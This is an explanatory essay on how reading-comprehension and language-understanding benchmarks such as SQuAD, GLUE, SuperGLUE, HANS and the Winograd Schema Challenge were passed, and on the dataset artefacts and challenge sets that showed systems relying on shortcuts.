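Bloomberg's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (January 2018) reported scores of 82.44 for Alibaba's system and 82.650 for Microsoft's, against 82.304 for people. Out of 10,000 questions, these leads amount to about 14 for Alibaba and 35 for Microsoft. The human figure is for exact match, the scoring rule with the largest penalty for disagreement about where an answer ends. Bloomberg did not mention F1, on which people scored 91.221.

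Both companies claimed to be first. Alibaba said Microsoft's result had become final a day after its own, while Microsoft later described its system as the first to match people. In a headline, Microsoft announced an AI that could read a document and answer questions about it "as well as a human". Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing, Luo Si, said machines could now answer objective questions such as "what causes rain" with high accuracy. He expected the technology to help with customer service and patients' medical questions.

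Some headlines went much further. The Verge's *No, machines can't read better than humans* (2018) quoted one claiming that robots could now read better than humans, "putting millions of jobs at risk".

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, praised the result but wrote that computers were still a long way from reading and comprehending general text as people do. *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines*, an Associated Press article, gives an example of this gap. When asked which Carolina Panthers player made the most interceptions in the 2015 season, Microsoft's system named Josh Norman instead of Kurt Coleman. The passage gave both totals, but the system failed to recognize that Coleman's seven interceptions were more than Norman's four.

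Full Fact rejected the claim that computers were getting better than humans at reading, because a system could answer any SQuAD question with "a single cut and paste". Percy Liang, who helped create SQuAD, told The Verge that even elementary school reading tests were harder, since they include questions about why a character did something or what would have happened otherwise. Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University, said that the human score was meant to check the quality of the dataset, not to measure people's abilities. Gary Marcus, who had proposed a harder comprehension test two years earlier, wrote in a post quoted by The Next Web that SQuAD showed machines could highlight relevant passages, not that they understood them.

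Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought that no system could do better than people on such a test, because people define which answers are correct. He found it impressive that the systems had matched people. His argument seems right about exact match. A system that scores above the human baseline agrees with the workers more often than one worker agrees with the rest, which is different from understanding the paragraph better.

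The achievement was still considerable. Rajpurkar pointed out that before SQuAD nobody could be certain that computers would ever answer factual questions about Wikipedia as well as people. He also said that many of the systems worked by pattern matching, and Liang gave the example of a system that looks for dates in the passage if the question contains the word "when".

### Taking away the question or the passage

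Well before the announcements, researchers had started to measure how well a system could score by relying on such patterns. One early study looked at CNN/Daily Mail, the fill-in-the-blank test based on news summaries. Its makers, at the AI company DeepMind, replaced every name with a code such as "entity6" so that a system could not answer from information it already had about the people in the news. A typical article had about 26 coded names to choose from.

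In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) sorted 100 of the CNN questions by hand according to what a reader would need to answer them, then compared the result with their own neural network's answers.

| What the question required | Questions | Right answers by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the same words around a name in the article | 13 | 13 |
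| Recognising one sentence as a paraphrase | 41 | 39 |
| Using partial clues, such as a shared word | 19 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing would do, because of errors in coding the names | 8 | 3 |
| Too ambiguous or hard for people | 17 | 1 |

Only two of the 100 questions required information from several sentences. A person could not confidently answer 25 of them, so a system could hardly score much above 75% except by luck. The network was already close to that limit, with about 74% on the full CNN test. Even a simple classifier, using features such as how often a name appeared in the article, scored 67.9% and beat all the neural networks that DeepMind had reported.

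The 97% figure that Gardner and colleagues cite from this study seems to come from the first three rows, which cover 73 of the 75 answerable questions. But more than half of those 73 involve recognising a paraphrase, which is a small but real part of understanding language. The study therefore shows that the questions rarely go beyond a single sentence, but not that matching identical words is enough to answer them.

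Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested how well systems could do with part of the input missing. They kept each system's design the same and corrupted the data. For the passage-only condition, they paired each passage with a random question. For the question-only condition, they replaced the passage with gibberish that contained the possible answers in random places. They called for every new dataset to come with question-only and passage-only scores as baselines.

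One of their datasets was bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks that researchers at Facebook had designed as a first step toward "AI-complete" question answering. A program generates the stories from templates, with a vocabulary of about 150 words. In a typical story, John is in the playground, Bob is in the office, John picks up the football and Bob goes to the kitchen. The reader has to work out where the football is.

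| Dataset and measure | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, F1 | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN, accuracy | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| bAbI task 2, accuracy | 100% | 17% | 86% |
| bAbI task 3, accuracy | 39% | 22% | 60% |

On 14 of the 20 bAbI tasks, a system given the passage but no usable question got more than half the answers right. On task 3, it did better without the question than with it. On task 18, the system scored 91% with the question alone and 93% with both the question and the passage. High scores on these tasks are therefore poor evidence of reading.

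SQuAD did well in Kaushik and Lipton's tests, and they called it unusually carefully designed. They also considered the CNN dataset more carefully designed than the other fill-in-the-blank datasets, although a system that wasn't shown the question could still pick the right name 38% of the time. A random guess among 26 names would be right about 4% of the time.

This is good evidence that SQuAD systems used both the question and the passage, but it does not show how they used them. Liang's date-spotting trick, for example, uses the word "when" from the question and a date from the passage. SQuAD's format also makes low question-only scores almost inevitable, because the answer is a piece of the passage, which a question-only system does not have.

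### Adding a misleading sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested directly for shortcuts of this sort. At the end of each paragraph, they added a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. The result was a challenge set, which is a group of test items on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. The new sentence should fool a system that had only learned to look for matching words near a name or date.

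According to one paragraph, John Elway was 38 when he led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII. When asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, a leading system correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the system changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

A program did most of the work of writing these sentences. For the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", the procedure was roughly as follows:

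1. Change the names and numbers to similar ones, and some other words to their opposites. Tesla becomes Tadakatsu, and 1880 becomes 1881.
2. Choose a false answer of the same type as the true one, such as Chicago in place of Prague.
3. Combine the two into a statement: "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."
4. Have online workers correct the grammar and throw out any sentence that contradicts the true answer.

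Jia and Liang ran the test on 16 published systems, using 1,000 SQuAD questions. In the main version, each question had up to five approved sentences, and each system was scored on its worst result among them. Average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and every system's score dropped sharply. When every system got the same randomly chosen sentence instead, the average was about 47, so using the worst result explains only part of the fall.

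People did much better. A majority vote of three workers scored 92.6 on the original questions, 89.2 with one random added sentence, and 79.5 with the worst of several. Some of that last drop comes from the method, because people make occasional mistakes and five attempts give more chances to catch one. When a person's answer went from right to wrong, the wrong answer came from the added sentence in only 27% of cases, compared with 97% for the systems.

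The added sentences were grammatical, and when Jia and Liang checked 100 cases that had fooled one system, they found only one in which the added sentence could be read as answering the question. A reader who understands the paragraph should have no trouble with them. Passing this test is therefore better evidence of understanding than answering the original questions correctly, and the failures are evidence that the systems relied heavily on similar wording. Nobody would put the sentence about Jeff Dean in a real article, though, so a system that fails the test can still be useful.

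The systems were also fooled less often when a question repeated a phrase from the paragraph word for word. Among the questions that one system still answered correctly, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original text, compared with 21% of those on which it was fooled.

Jia and Liang trained one system on paragraphs with misleading sentences, which raised its F1 on the altered test from 34.8 to 70.4. When they used different false answers and put the misleading sentence at the start of the paragraph, the retrained system scored only 39.2, against 34.3 for the same system without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the particular false answers it had seen.

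In response, *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) varied the training sentences by placing them in random positions and drawing on a wider set of false answers, so that a system could not succeed by ignoring one place in the text. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020) adapted the test to multiple-choice exams by building the misleading sentences from the exams' wrong options.

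### Taking away skills

By 2019 researchers had much stronger systems, such as Google's BERT. BERT learned general patterns of language from a large amount of text, a stage called pretraining, before researchers trained it further on a particular task. *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2019) used the larger version of BERT to examine what ten datasets required of a system.

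They listed 12 skills, such as following word order or working out what a pronoun refers to. For each skill, they altered the text to make that skill useless and tested BERT again. If BERT answered a question correctly both before and after the change, they concluded that the question could be solved without that skill.

The table gives some of their results for SQuAD 1.1. Content words include nouns and verbs, and function words include "the", "of" and "not".

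| Text that BERT received | F1 | Share of the original score |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.5 | 100% |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3 | 99% |
| Content words only | 80.7 | 88% |
| Only the sentences most similar to the question | 68.5 | 75% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 68% |
| Every word replaced by a code | 61.2 | 67% |
| All words of the passage shuffled | 35.9 | 39% |
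| Function words only | 17.4 | 19% |

Across all ten datasets, BERT kept on average 89.2% of its score when given only content words and 78.5% when the words in each sentence were shuffled. Changing the order of the sentences lowered its score by less than 5%.

In the coded text, each code gave only a word's part of speech and a number, such as "noun27", and the same word had the same code in the question and the passage. When asked in code to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared in Lourdes in 1858, BERT answered "noun27 noun28 noun29", the code for Saint Bernadette Soubirous. The researchers had trained BERT on coded text for this condition, so it had learned to find answers from patterns of repeated codes without access to the words' meanings.

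The shuffling was a little milder than it sounds, because the researchers kept the right answer intact by cutting the text into segments as long as the answer and shuffling those. But BERT had trained on normal sentences, which put it at a disadvantage. When the researchers shuffled all its training sentences for this task too, its F1 on SQuAD 1.1 rose from 62.1 to 82.4, or 90% of the original score. BERT had still been trained on ordinary word order in pretraining.

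The experiment does not show that BERT could not use grammar, because a system may have a skill and not need it for a particular question. Sugawara and colleagues tested people on 20 SQuAD questions that BERT had answered correctly. People, who do know grammar, could still find good grounds for an answer to all 20 when they saw only the content words, and to 14 when the words of each sentence were shuffled.

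The result is about the questions. If a question can be answered without grammar, a right answer is not evidence that the system knows grammar. If a system that lacks a skill gets a question wrong, that doesn't prove the question requires the skill, because another system might answer it without that skill. Jia and Liang's experiment supports a stronger conclusion about the systems, because the systems gave wrong answers where people who understood the paragraph gave right ones.

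### Unanswerable questions and larger models

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang responded to some of these criticisms in 2018 with SQuAD 2.0, a harder version of their test. It keeps the old questions and adds 53,775 that the paragraphs do not answer, according to *Question Answering Survey* (2021). For the paragraph about Elway, one such question might be which quarterback was 38 in a different Super Bowl, and the system should give no answer. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) groups SQuAD 2.0 with the added-sentence test because both examine whether a system is overconfident.

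The new questions did not stay difficult for long. The following year, BERT reached an F1 of 81.9 on SQuAD 2.0 in experiments by Sugawara and colleagues. A system that marked every question as unanswerable would have scored about 50, since roughly half of the questions in those experiments had no answer.

BERT also scored 80.6 on SQuAD 2.0 after training and testing on passages whose words were all shuffled. This suggests that a system could often identify which questions had answers without using word order. But the score may be misleading, because the shuffling itself may have left a clue to which questions had answers. The researchers shuffled segments as long as the answer, and an unanswerable question has no answer to set the length.

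Larger pretrained models have improved in some respects. In *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) studied five models, from a small BERT to the large version of RoBERTa, which has a similar design. They looked at how the models compare things and how they work out which person or thing a word such as "he" refers to.

To test comparison, they used questions such as which of two films came out earlier, then changed "earlier" to "later" so that the right answer changed too. A system that understood the comparison should get both versions right. They also estimated which words most influenced each answer, to see whether the system relied on the words a competent reader would use. To test pronouns and similar references, they added a sentence that changed the right answer while leaving the old answer in the text.

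The larger models were more likely to rely on the right information when comparing things, but not when working out what words refer to. They also had trouble applying what they had learned to unfamiliar cases. Ray Choudhury and colleagues concluded that the models were still learning particular word patterns rather than the general principle of comparison. This is evidence that making models larger had not solved the problem by 2022, though the methods for estimating a word's influence do not always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

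These results do not show how the language models of 2025 and 2026 would do. Researchers had trained the earlier systems on SQuAD or similar datasets, so those systems could have learned patterns specific to one test. Current language models can answer questions about a paragraph without that special training, and the sentence about Jeff Dean probably would not mislead the best of them. But Jia and Liang published their code and data in 2017, so a current model's training data may include the altered paragraphs or discussions of them. A convincing test would use new paragraphs and vary the position and wording of the misleading sentences, because a system that had learned to handle the original sentences failed when Jia and Liang moved them.

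## GLUE and SuperGLUE: tests named for general language understanding

SQuAD was one test with one format, so a system could score well by learning patterns specific to it. In 2018, researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind combined nine tests into a benchmark called General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE). Systems outscored people on it about a year later, and mostly the same team released a harder version, SuperGLUE. Systems had outscored people on SuperGLUE by early 2021.

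### The case for a bundle of tests

Most language programs of the time could handle only the task they were trained on, whereas people use the same knowledge of English for a contract, a joke or a film review. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built *GLUE* to encourage programs that carried knowledge from one task to another. It averages a system's scores on nine existing datasets. The smallest has only 634 training items, and Wang and colleagues expected a system to need knowledge gained elsewhere to do well on tasks with so little training data.

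The tasks also seemed too different for any single shortcut to work on all of them. For example, looking for a date if the question contains "when" helps on SQuAD but doesn't help decide whether a film review is favourable.

A system can learn a different shortcut for each task, so it doesn't need one that works on all of them. GLUE's rules let researchers train a separate copy of a model on each dataset, and the GLUE team later tested BERT on SuperGLUE this way.

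| What the system must decide | GLUE datasets |
|---|---|
| Is this string of words an acceptable English sentence? | CoLA |
| Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | SST-2 |
| How close in meaning are these two sentences or questions? | MRPC, QQP, STS-B |
| Does one sentence follow from the other? | MNLI, RTE |
| Does this sentence contain the answer to that question? | QNLI, adapted from SQuAD |
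| Does the sentence with a name in place of the pronoun follow from the original? | WNLI, adapted from Winograd items |

Seven of GLUE's nine tasks involve comparing two short pieces of text. Shared words could be a useful clue in many of them, so the tasks probably share weaknesses. GLUE also covers little of what reading a story or an article involves, because no task uses more than a pair of sentences.

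### Passing the GLUE baseline

The best system at launch scored 70.0, and Wang and colleagues concluded that GLUE was beyond current methods. OpenAI's first GPT model reached 72.8 in June 2018 and BERT reached 80.5 in October. Sam Bowman, a computational linguist who led the project, described the field's reaction to BERT as incredulity in Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*

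Nangia and Bowman (2019) published the first overall human baseline for GLUE in *Human vs. Muppet*. They gave online workers short instructions and 20 practice items for each task, then collected five answers to each of up to 500 test items. The majority answers scored 87.1, and by early July 2019 the best system had scored 88.4.

Nangia and Bowman had good reason to call their estimate of human performance conservative. In one task the system must say whether two questions from the website Quora are equivalent. BERT trained on 364,000 examples, while the workers had 20. Nangia and Bowman could not work out from the data what rule the official answers followed, so they could not explain it to the workers. BERT's F1 on the task was 72.1, against 59.5 for people. Across all nine tasks, on only the items where all five workers agreed, people averaged 93.7 and BERT 83.5. That selection favours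 people, since they tend to agree on items they find clear, but the result suggests that vague rules had lowered the human score.

BERT's average score fell from 80.5 to 68.5 when it was trained on at most 500 examples per task. General intelligence includes doing well on new tasks, so the number of examples a system needs matters as well as its final score. On that measure, BERT was far behind people who had seen 20 examples.

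GLUE came with a separate diagnostic set of 1,100 items, which experts wrote to cover points such as negation and quantity. One item compares "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" with "I have never seen a hummingbird." The second sentence implies the first, but not the reverse. On a scale where guessing earns about 0 and perfect answers earn 1, language researchers averaged 0.80. By mid-2019, systems had beaten GLUE's overall human baseline but had reached only 0.42 on the diagnostic set. The gap partly reflects a higher human standard, since the researchers were experts.

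### SuperGLUE and ReCoRD

To build GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) invited proposals from other researchers and received about 30. They looked for tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do and BERT could not, and chose eight. In one, the system must decide whether the more likely cause of "My body cast a shadow over the grass" is that the sun was rising or that someone cut the grass. In another, it must say whether "board" has the same meaning in "room and board" and "nailed boards across the windows". Three of the eight tasks require reading a paragraph or more. Their best BERT-based system averaged 71.5, compared with 89.8 for people.

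One of the reading tasks is ReCoRD, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *ReCoRD*, designed to require common sense. They built it as follows:

1. They took news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and used the opening paragraphs, with the editors' bullet points, as the passage.
2. They picked sentences from the rest of the article and blanked out one name in each. The system has to choose the missing name from those in the passage.
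3. They removed the 68% of items that an existing reading system answered correctly.
4. They gave the remaining 244,000 items to online workers and kept only items that the workers answered correctly.

One passage describes a lawsuit claiming that Led Zeppelin took "Stairway to Heaven" from "Taurus", a song by the band Spirit. The test item is a sentence with a song title left blank, which says that parts of "Stairway to Heaven" sound almost identical to significant portions of the missing song. The passage doesn't mention this similarity, but a reader knows that such lawsuits are about songs that sound alike and fills in "Taurus".

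Zhang and colleagues examined 100 ReCoRD items and judged that 75 needed common sense, while only 3 could be answered just by recognising a paraphrase. People scored an F1 of 91.69 and the best system 46.65. The way the team chose the items exaggerates this gap between people and machines, although the items look much harder than SQuAD's. Workers had answered only about half of the 244,000 items correctly, and for the test set the team kept only items that two workers had got right and a machine had got wrong. BERT scored 72.0 on ReCoRD the following year.

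No system beat the overall human score of 89.8 on SuperGLUE until January 2021, when Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, described all eight tasks as effectively saturated, meaning that the best systems scored too high to be told apart.

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Tedeschi and colleagues judged the human baselines in such comparisons to be unreliable. The human scores for four of the SuperGLUE tasks came from earlier papers, and the SuperGLUE team measured the others itself. A human score was usually the majority vote of several workers, so it does not show how well one person does.

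According to the audit, the SuperGLUE team based each human score it measured on 100 items. With so few items, chance could move a score of 90% by about 6 points in either direction. That is much larger than DeBERTa's overall lead of half a point, although an average over eight tasks varies less than a single score.

### Guessing the answer from one sentence

Inference tasks are the strongest candidates for a test of general language understanding. The system is given a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Almost any feature of language can affect the answer, so some researchers argued that a system could do well only if it could handle nearly the full complexity of language (quoted in Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018).

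The largest datasets of this kind were SNLI, whose premises are captions of photographs, and MNLI, which covers more kinds of text and is part of GLUE. For both, researchers showed online workers a premise and had them write one hypothesis of each type. The SNLI instructions used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and gave these examples:

| Type | Example in the instructions | Habit seen in workers' own sentences |
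|---|---|---|
| Follows | There are animals outdoors. | Use a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog" |
| Neither | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Add a purpose or a cause |
| Contradicts | The pets are sitting on a couch. | Describe a different activity, such as sleeping |

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, thought that the examples had probably encouraged these habits. Workers also often contradicted a premise by adding a word such as "not", "nobody" or "never". For a picture of a woman selling bamboo sticks, one contradiction was that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Sentence length was also a clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words were of the "neither" type.

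Both teams trained models that saw only the hypothesis. Their scores are partial-input baselines, like Kaushik and Lipton's question-only and passage-only scores. Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise can't be determined without the premise, so these models should do little better than guessing on an unbiased dataset.

| Accuracy | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer | 34% | 35% |
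| Hypothesis only, Gururangan and colleagues | 67% | 54% |
| Hypothesis only, Poliak and colleagues | 69% | 56% |
| Premise and hypothesis, best of three systems | 87% | 77% |

Poliak and colleagues tested a model that saw only the hypotheses, not the premises, on ten inference datasets. On six, it did better than always guessing the most common answer. On one of these, about the roles that people and things play in an event, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. They noted that some of this success might be legitimate, because a hypothesis can be unlikely whatever the premise says. But general knowledge cannot explain why the word "nobody" should signal a contradiction.

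Gururangan and colleagues tested how much full systems depended on the clues by dividing the test items into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only model got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best system scored 93% on the easy SNLI items and 73% on the hard ones. For MNLI the figures were 88% and 64%. Systems did use the premise, since 73% is well above chance, but their overall scores overstated how well they could judge inferences.

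Removing the easy items can create other problems. If researchers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a clue that an item belongs to one of the other two types. Many easy items also test things a system should know, such as that a dog is an animal.

### HANS and word overlap

A system may use both the premise and the hypothesis and still take a shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that systems were checking whether all the words of the hypothesis occurred in the premise. They built a challenge set called HANS. Like the misleading sentences that Jia and Liang added to SQuAD, its items help distinguish systems that have the skill being tested from those that rely on a suspected shortcut.

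Take the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" with two different premises:

| Premise | Are all the hypothesis's words in it? | Answer from the shortcut | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | Yes | Follows | Follows |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | Yes | Follows | Does not follow |

In the second premise, the money goes from the judge to the actor. The two premises contain exactly the same words, so a reader has to use the grammar to see this. A system that only compares words must give the same answer to both.

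McCoy and colleagues also tested two narrower shortcuts. Under the first, a premise implies any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". Under the second, a premise implies any complete clause it contains, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". They generated 30,000 items from templates, and the shortcuts give the right answer on half of them.

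The MNLI training data gave them reason to expect these habits. They counted 2,158 items on which the word-overlap rule is right and 261 on which it is wrong, so the rule is right about 89% of the time when it applies. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A system could keep the word-overlap rule and handle those 133 with a second crude rule.

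All four systems tested, including BERT, had done well on MNLI. On HANS, they were almost always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise, but usually right less than 10% of the time when it did not. BERT scored 0% on items that swapped the two people, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Guessing would score about 50%, so scores near zero point to a consistent wrong rule.

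BERT did better on some other items, correctly rejecting 49% of hypotheses taken from an "if" clause. But it wrongly accepted every hypothesis taken from the main clause of such a sentence. "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" does not imply that the lawyer danced, because the doctor may not have resigned.

BERT may have had the necessary grammar despite these failures. McCoy and colleagues cite a study in which it did well at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. They think that training on MNLI did too little to make BERT use what it had learned. Adding items like those in HANS to the training data made the errors less severe, which supports this explanation.

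### A cue in an argument test

BERT also came close to human performance on a test of argument outside GLUE. The system is given a claim, such as "smoking causes cancer", and a reason, such as studies that have found a link, and must choose the assumption that connects them. Here the correct choice would be "scientific studies are credible" rather than "scientific studies are expensive". BERT scored 77 in 2019 when Niven and Kao, of National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan, tested it, Quanta Magazine reports. People without practice average 80.

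Niven and Kao doubted that BERT could reason so well and looked for clues in the wording. Choosing the assumption that contained "not" gave the right answer 61% of the time. When they balanced such cues between right and wrong answers, BERT scored 53%, about the same as guessing. This is one of the clearest cases in the literature of a score that looked like evidence of reasoning but depended almost entirely on such cues.

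Bowman told Quanta that no single trick would solve all of GLUE, but that the many shortcuts in its data would "really help". He also thought that BERT had learned something substantial about language, though it was far from a comprehensive and reliable understanding of English. The experiments fit this view. BERT failed badly on particular items, but a system using only the known shortcuts could not have matched BERT's scores on the whole benchmark.

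### Can a dataset be general?

Raji and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). Any dataset is finite, and particular people chose its texts and tasks for particular purposes, so it cannot represent the ability to understand language, which has no such limits. In their account, researchers had nevertheless come to treat GLUE as a general marker of progress, encouraged by its creators' description of it as a "general-purpose evaluation of language understanding".

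A finite test can be evidence of a broader ability if it fairly samples the situations that matter. A driving test, for example, covers only a few roads but gives an examiner some evidence of how a person will drive on others. It is hard to see what GLUE's nine tasks were a fair sample of. They were chosen from existing datasets, and SuperGLUE's tasks were chosen partly because they were difficult for BERT. SuperGLUE also gives every task equal weight, because there was no principled way to set the weights. An average SuperGLUE score of 90 therefore has no clear meaning beyond the benchmark's eight tasks.

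The SuperGLUE paper makes a more modest claim than the benchmarks' names suggest. It presents SuperGLUE as a measure of progress toward general-purpose language understanding. It also says that GLUE was no longer suitable for measuring progress after systems passed its human baseline, and that much remained to be done.

The practice that Raji and colleagues criticised is still common. Bean and colleagues had 29 reviewers examine how the papers for 445 language-model benchmarks, published between 2018 and 2024, connected their scores with the abilities they named. About 78% of the papers defined the ability, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. About 53% offered evidence for construct validity. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so readers of most papers could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

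About 43% of the benchmarks reused items from earlier ones, as GLUE had done, and 27% relied at least partly on whatever data were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones. The percentages are approximate, because agreement was only moderate on the 46 papers that two people reviewed, but a few disputed judgements are unlikely to change the main pattern.

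### Repairing benchmarks

Bowman and Dahl agreed that evaluation was broken but wanted to repair benchmarks rather than give them up. They set four conditions:

- A better score should be strong evidence of greater skill at the task. The items must cover the full range of language involved, and no system should get near human scores by using artefacts.
- The official answers should be right and unambiguous.
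- The test should be large or hard enough to detect differences that matter. Confirming a rise in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as confirming a rise from 80% to 81%.
- The test should reveal harmful social biases and should not reward them.

They believed that no benchmark for a broad and difficult language task met all four. Their example of ambiguity is whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some officials have argued that a burrito is a sandwich. A trained system can learn which answer the majority usually gives, so it has the same advantage over individual people as on SQuAD.

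Bowman and Dahl also criticised the popular remedy of keeping only the items that an existing model gets wrong. ReCoRD used this method, and so did *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a harder inference dataset. Models that saw only the hypothesis did poorly on it, as intended. But in two of its three rounds, a leading model scored only about 43% when given both premise and hypothesis, against about 42% with the hypothesis alone. These rounds were too hard to show whether the model could use the premise at all. Bowman and Dahl noted that this filtering can remove whole skills that the older model had mastered. A new model can also score higher than the old one merely by making different mistakes.

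In 2022 Bowman warned against underclaiming, his term for the opposite error to hype. Researchers often cite the failures of outdated models as if they were limits of current ones, which he thought damaged their credibility and left people less prepared for more capable systems. HANS is easy to misuse this way because its best-known result is for the smaller version of BERT. Larger models such as RoBERTa, trained on the same MNLI data, later did better on HANS, though still well below their MNLI scores. BERT's 0% remains good evidence that a high MNLI score did not require understanding who did what to whom, but it is little evidence of what a language model of 2026 can do.

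### Artefacts in 2026

Newer models can still learn shortcuts when their training data contain them. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) studies fact verification, in which a system decides whether the given evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is not enough to tell. Dataset makers have to construct the "not enough" items, and may do so by leaving the evidence blank, attaching an unrelated passage, or finding a passage on the right topic that does not settle the claim.

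Qiu and colleagues trained a small version of DeBERTa on "not enough" items that had only a placeholder in place of evidence. It then recognised other placeholders perfectly. But when they gave it 54 relevant passages that human reviewers had confirmed to be insufficient, it recognised none as insufficient and labelled most as supporting the claim. When the same model was trained instead on passages that resembled the claim without settling it, it recognised 69%. An ordinary benchmark score could hide this difference, because the first model would score perfectly on a test built with placeholders.

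They also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from 2024 that can follow instructions without extra training. It handled the difficult items well at first, but after training on placeholders alone, it failed in the same way as DeBERTa in all five runs. Training on a mixture of constructions avoided most of the damage. The experiment shows that training can replace a skill a model already has with a shortcut, but because the placeholders were deliberately crude, it does not measure how common such failures are in practice. Researchers now often test language models without first training them on the benchmark, which removes this danger. However, a model could still earn credit on a badly made test just for noticing that the evidence is missing.

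## The Winograd Schema Challenge: a test designed to require common sense

GLUE's designers mostly reused existing datasets, and other researchers found the artefacts afterwards. Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, the source of GLUE's WNLI task, in 2010. Its designers instead listed the shortcuts they could think of, tried to write items on which those shortcuts would fail, and stated in advance what a high score would mean. Systems stayed near chance until 2018 and passed 90% in 2019. Two of the original proponents then concluded that the test had not measured common sense.

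### One word that changes the answer

The test is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "feared" becomes "advocated", they take it to mean the demonstrators. Levesque's best-known example works the same way:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
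- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

With "large", readers take "it" to mean the trophy, and with "small", the suitcase. A pair like this is called a Winograd schema, and its two sentences are called twins. The system sees one twin, chosen at random, and picks which of the two nouns the pronoun refers to.

Grammar doesn't help identify what "it" refers to, because the twin sentences have the same structure and "it" could stand for either noun. The table shows how a system that follows a fixed rule performs.

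| Rule | "too large" (trophy) | "too small" (suitcase) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the nearest noun | suitcase, wrong | suitcase, right |
| Choose the subject of the sentence | trophy, right | trophy, wrong |
| Work out which object's size would stop the trophy going in | trophy, right | suitcase, right |

Any clue that ignores the changed word is right for exactly one twin, so it earns 50% on average.

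The changed word could still give the answer away, so the designers added more conditions. They ruled out pairs such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]", since pills cannot be pregnant. They also ruled out pairs that a system could solve by counting which words occur together. In a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast, "fast" appears far more often near "racecar" than near "school bus", whereas "large" and "small" go about equally well with trophies and suitcases. Both sentences in a pair also had to sound natural enough that a reader might not notice the ambiguity.

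### The inference stated in advance

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern presented the test as an alternative to the Turing Test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation. They expected that access to a large collection of English text would not help a computer much unless someone had posted the answers on the web.

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) later wrote that the challenge's proponents had believed a score reliably above 50% would show something significant about understanding, and that a claim to human-level ability would require a score close to 100%. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern were among the paper's authors, though Levesque was not.

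The proponents were confident because people seem to use many kinds of knowledge to answer the items. In one schema, Bob paid for Charlie's college education, but Charlie acts as though it never happened, and "he" is described as either hurt or ungrateful. To work out whom "he" refers to, a reader has to know that college is expensive and that people expect gratitude for large gifts. The proponents thought that a system able to reason with such knowledge would also know much more and have some way to learn the rest. They therefore expected that solving the challenge would lead to machines that could do tasks people had considered unique to human intelligence.

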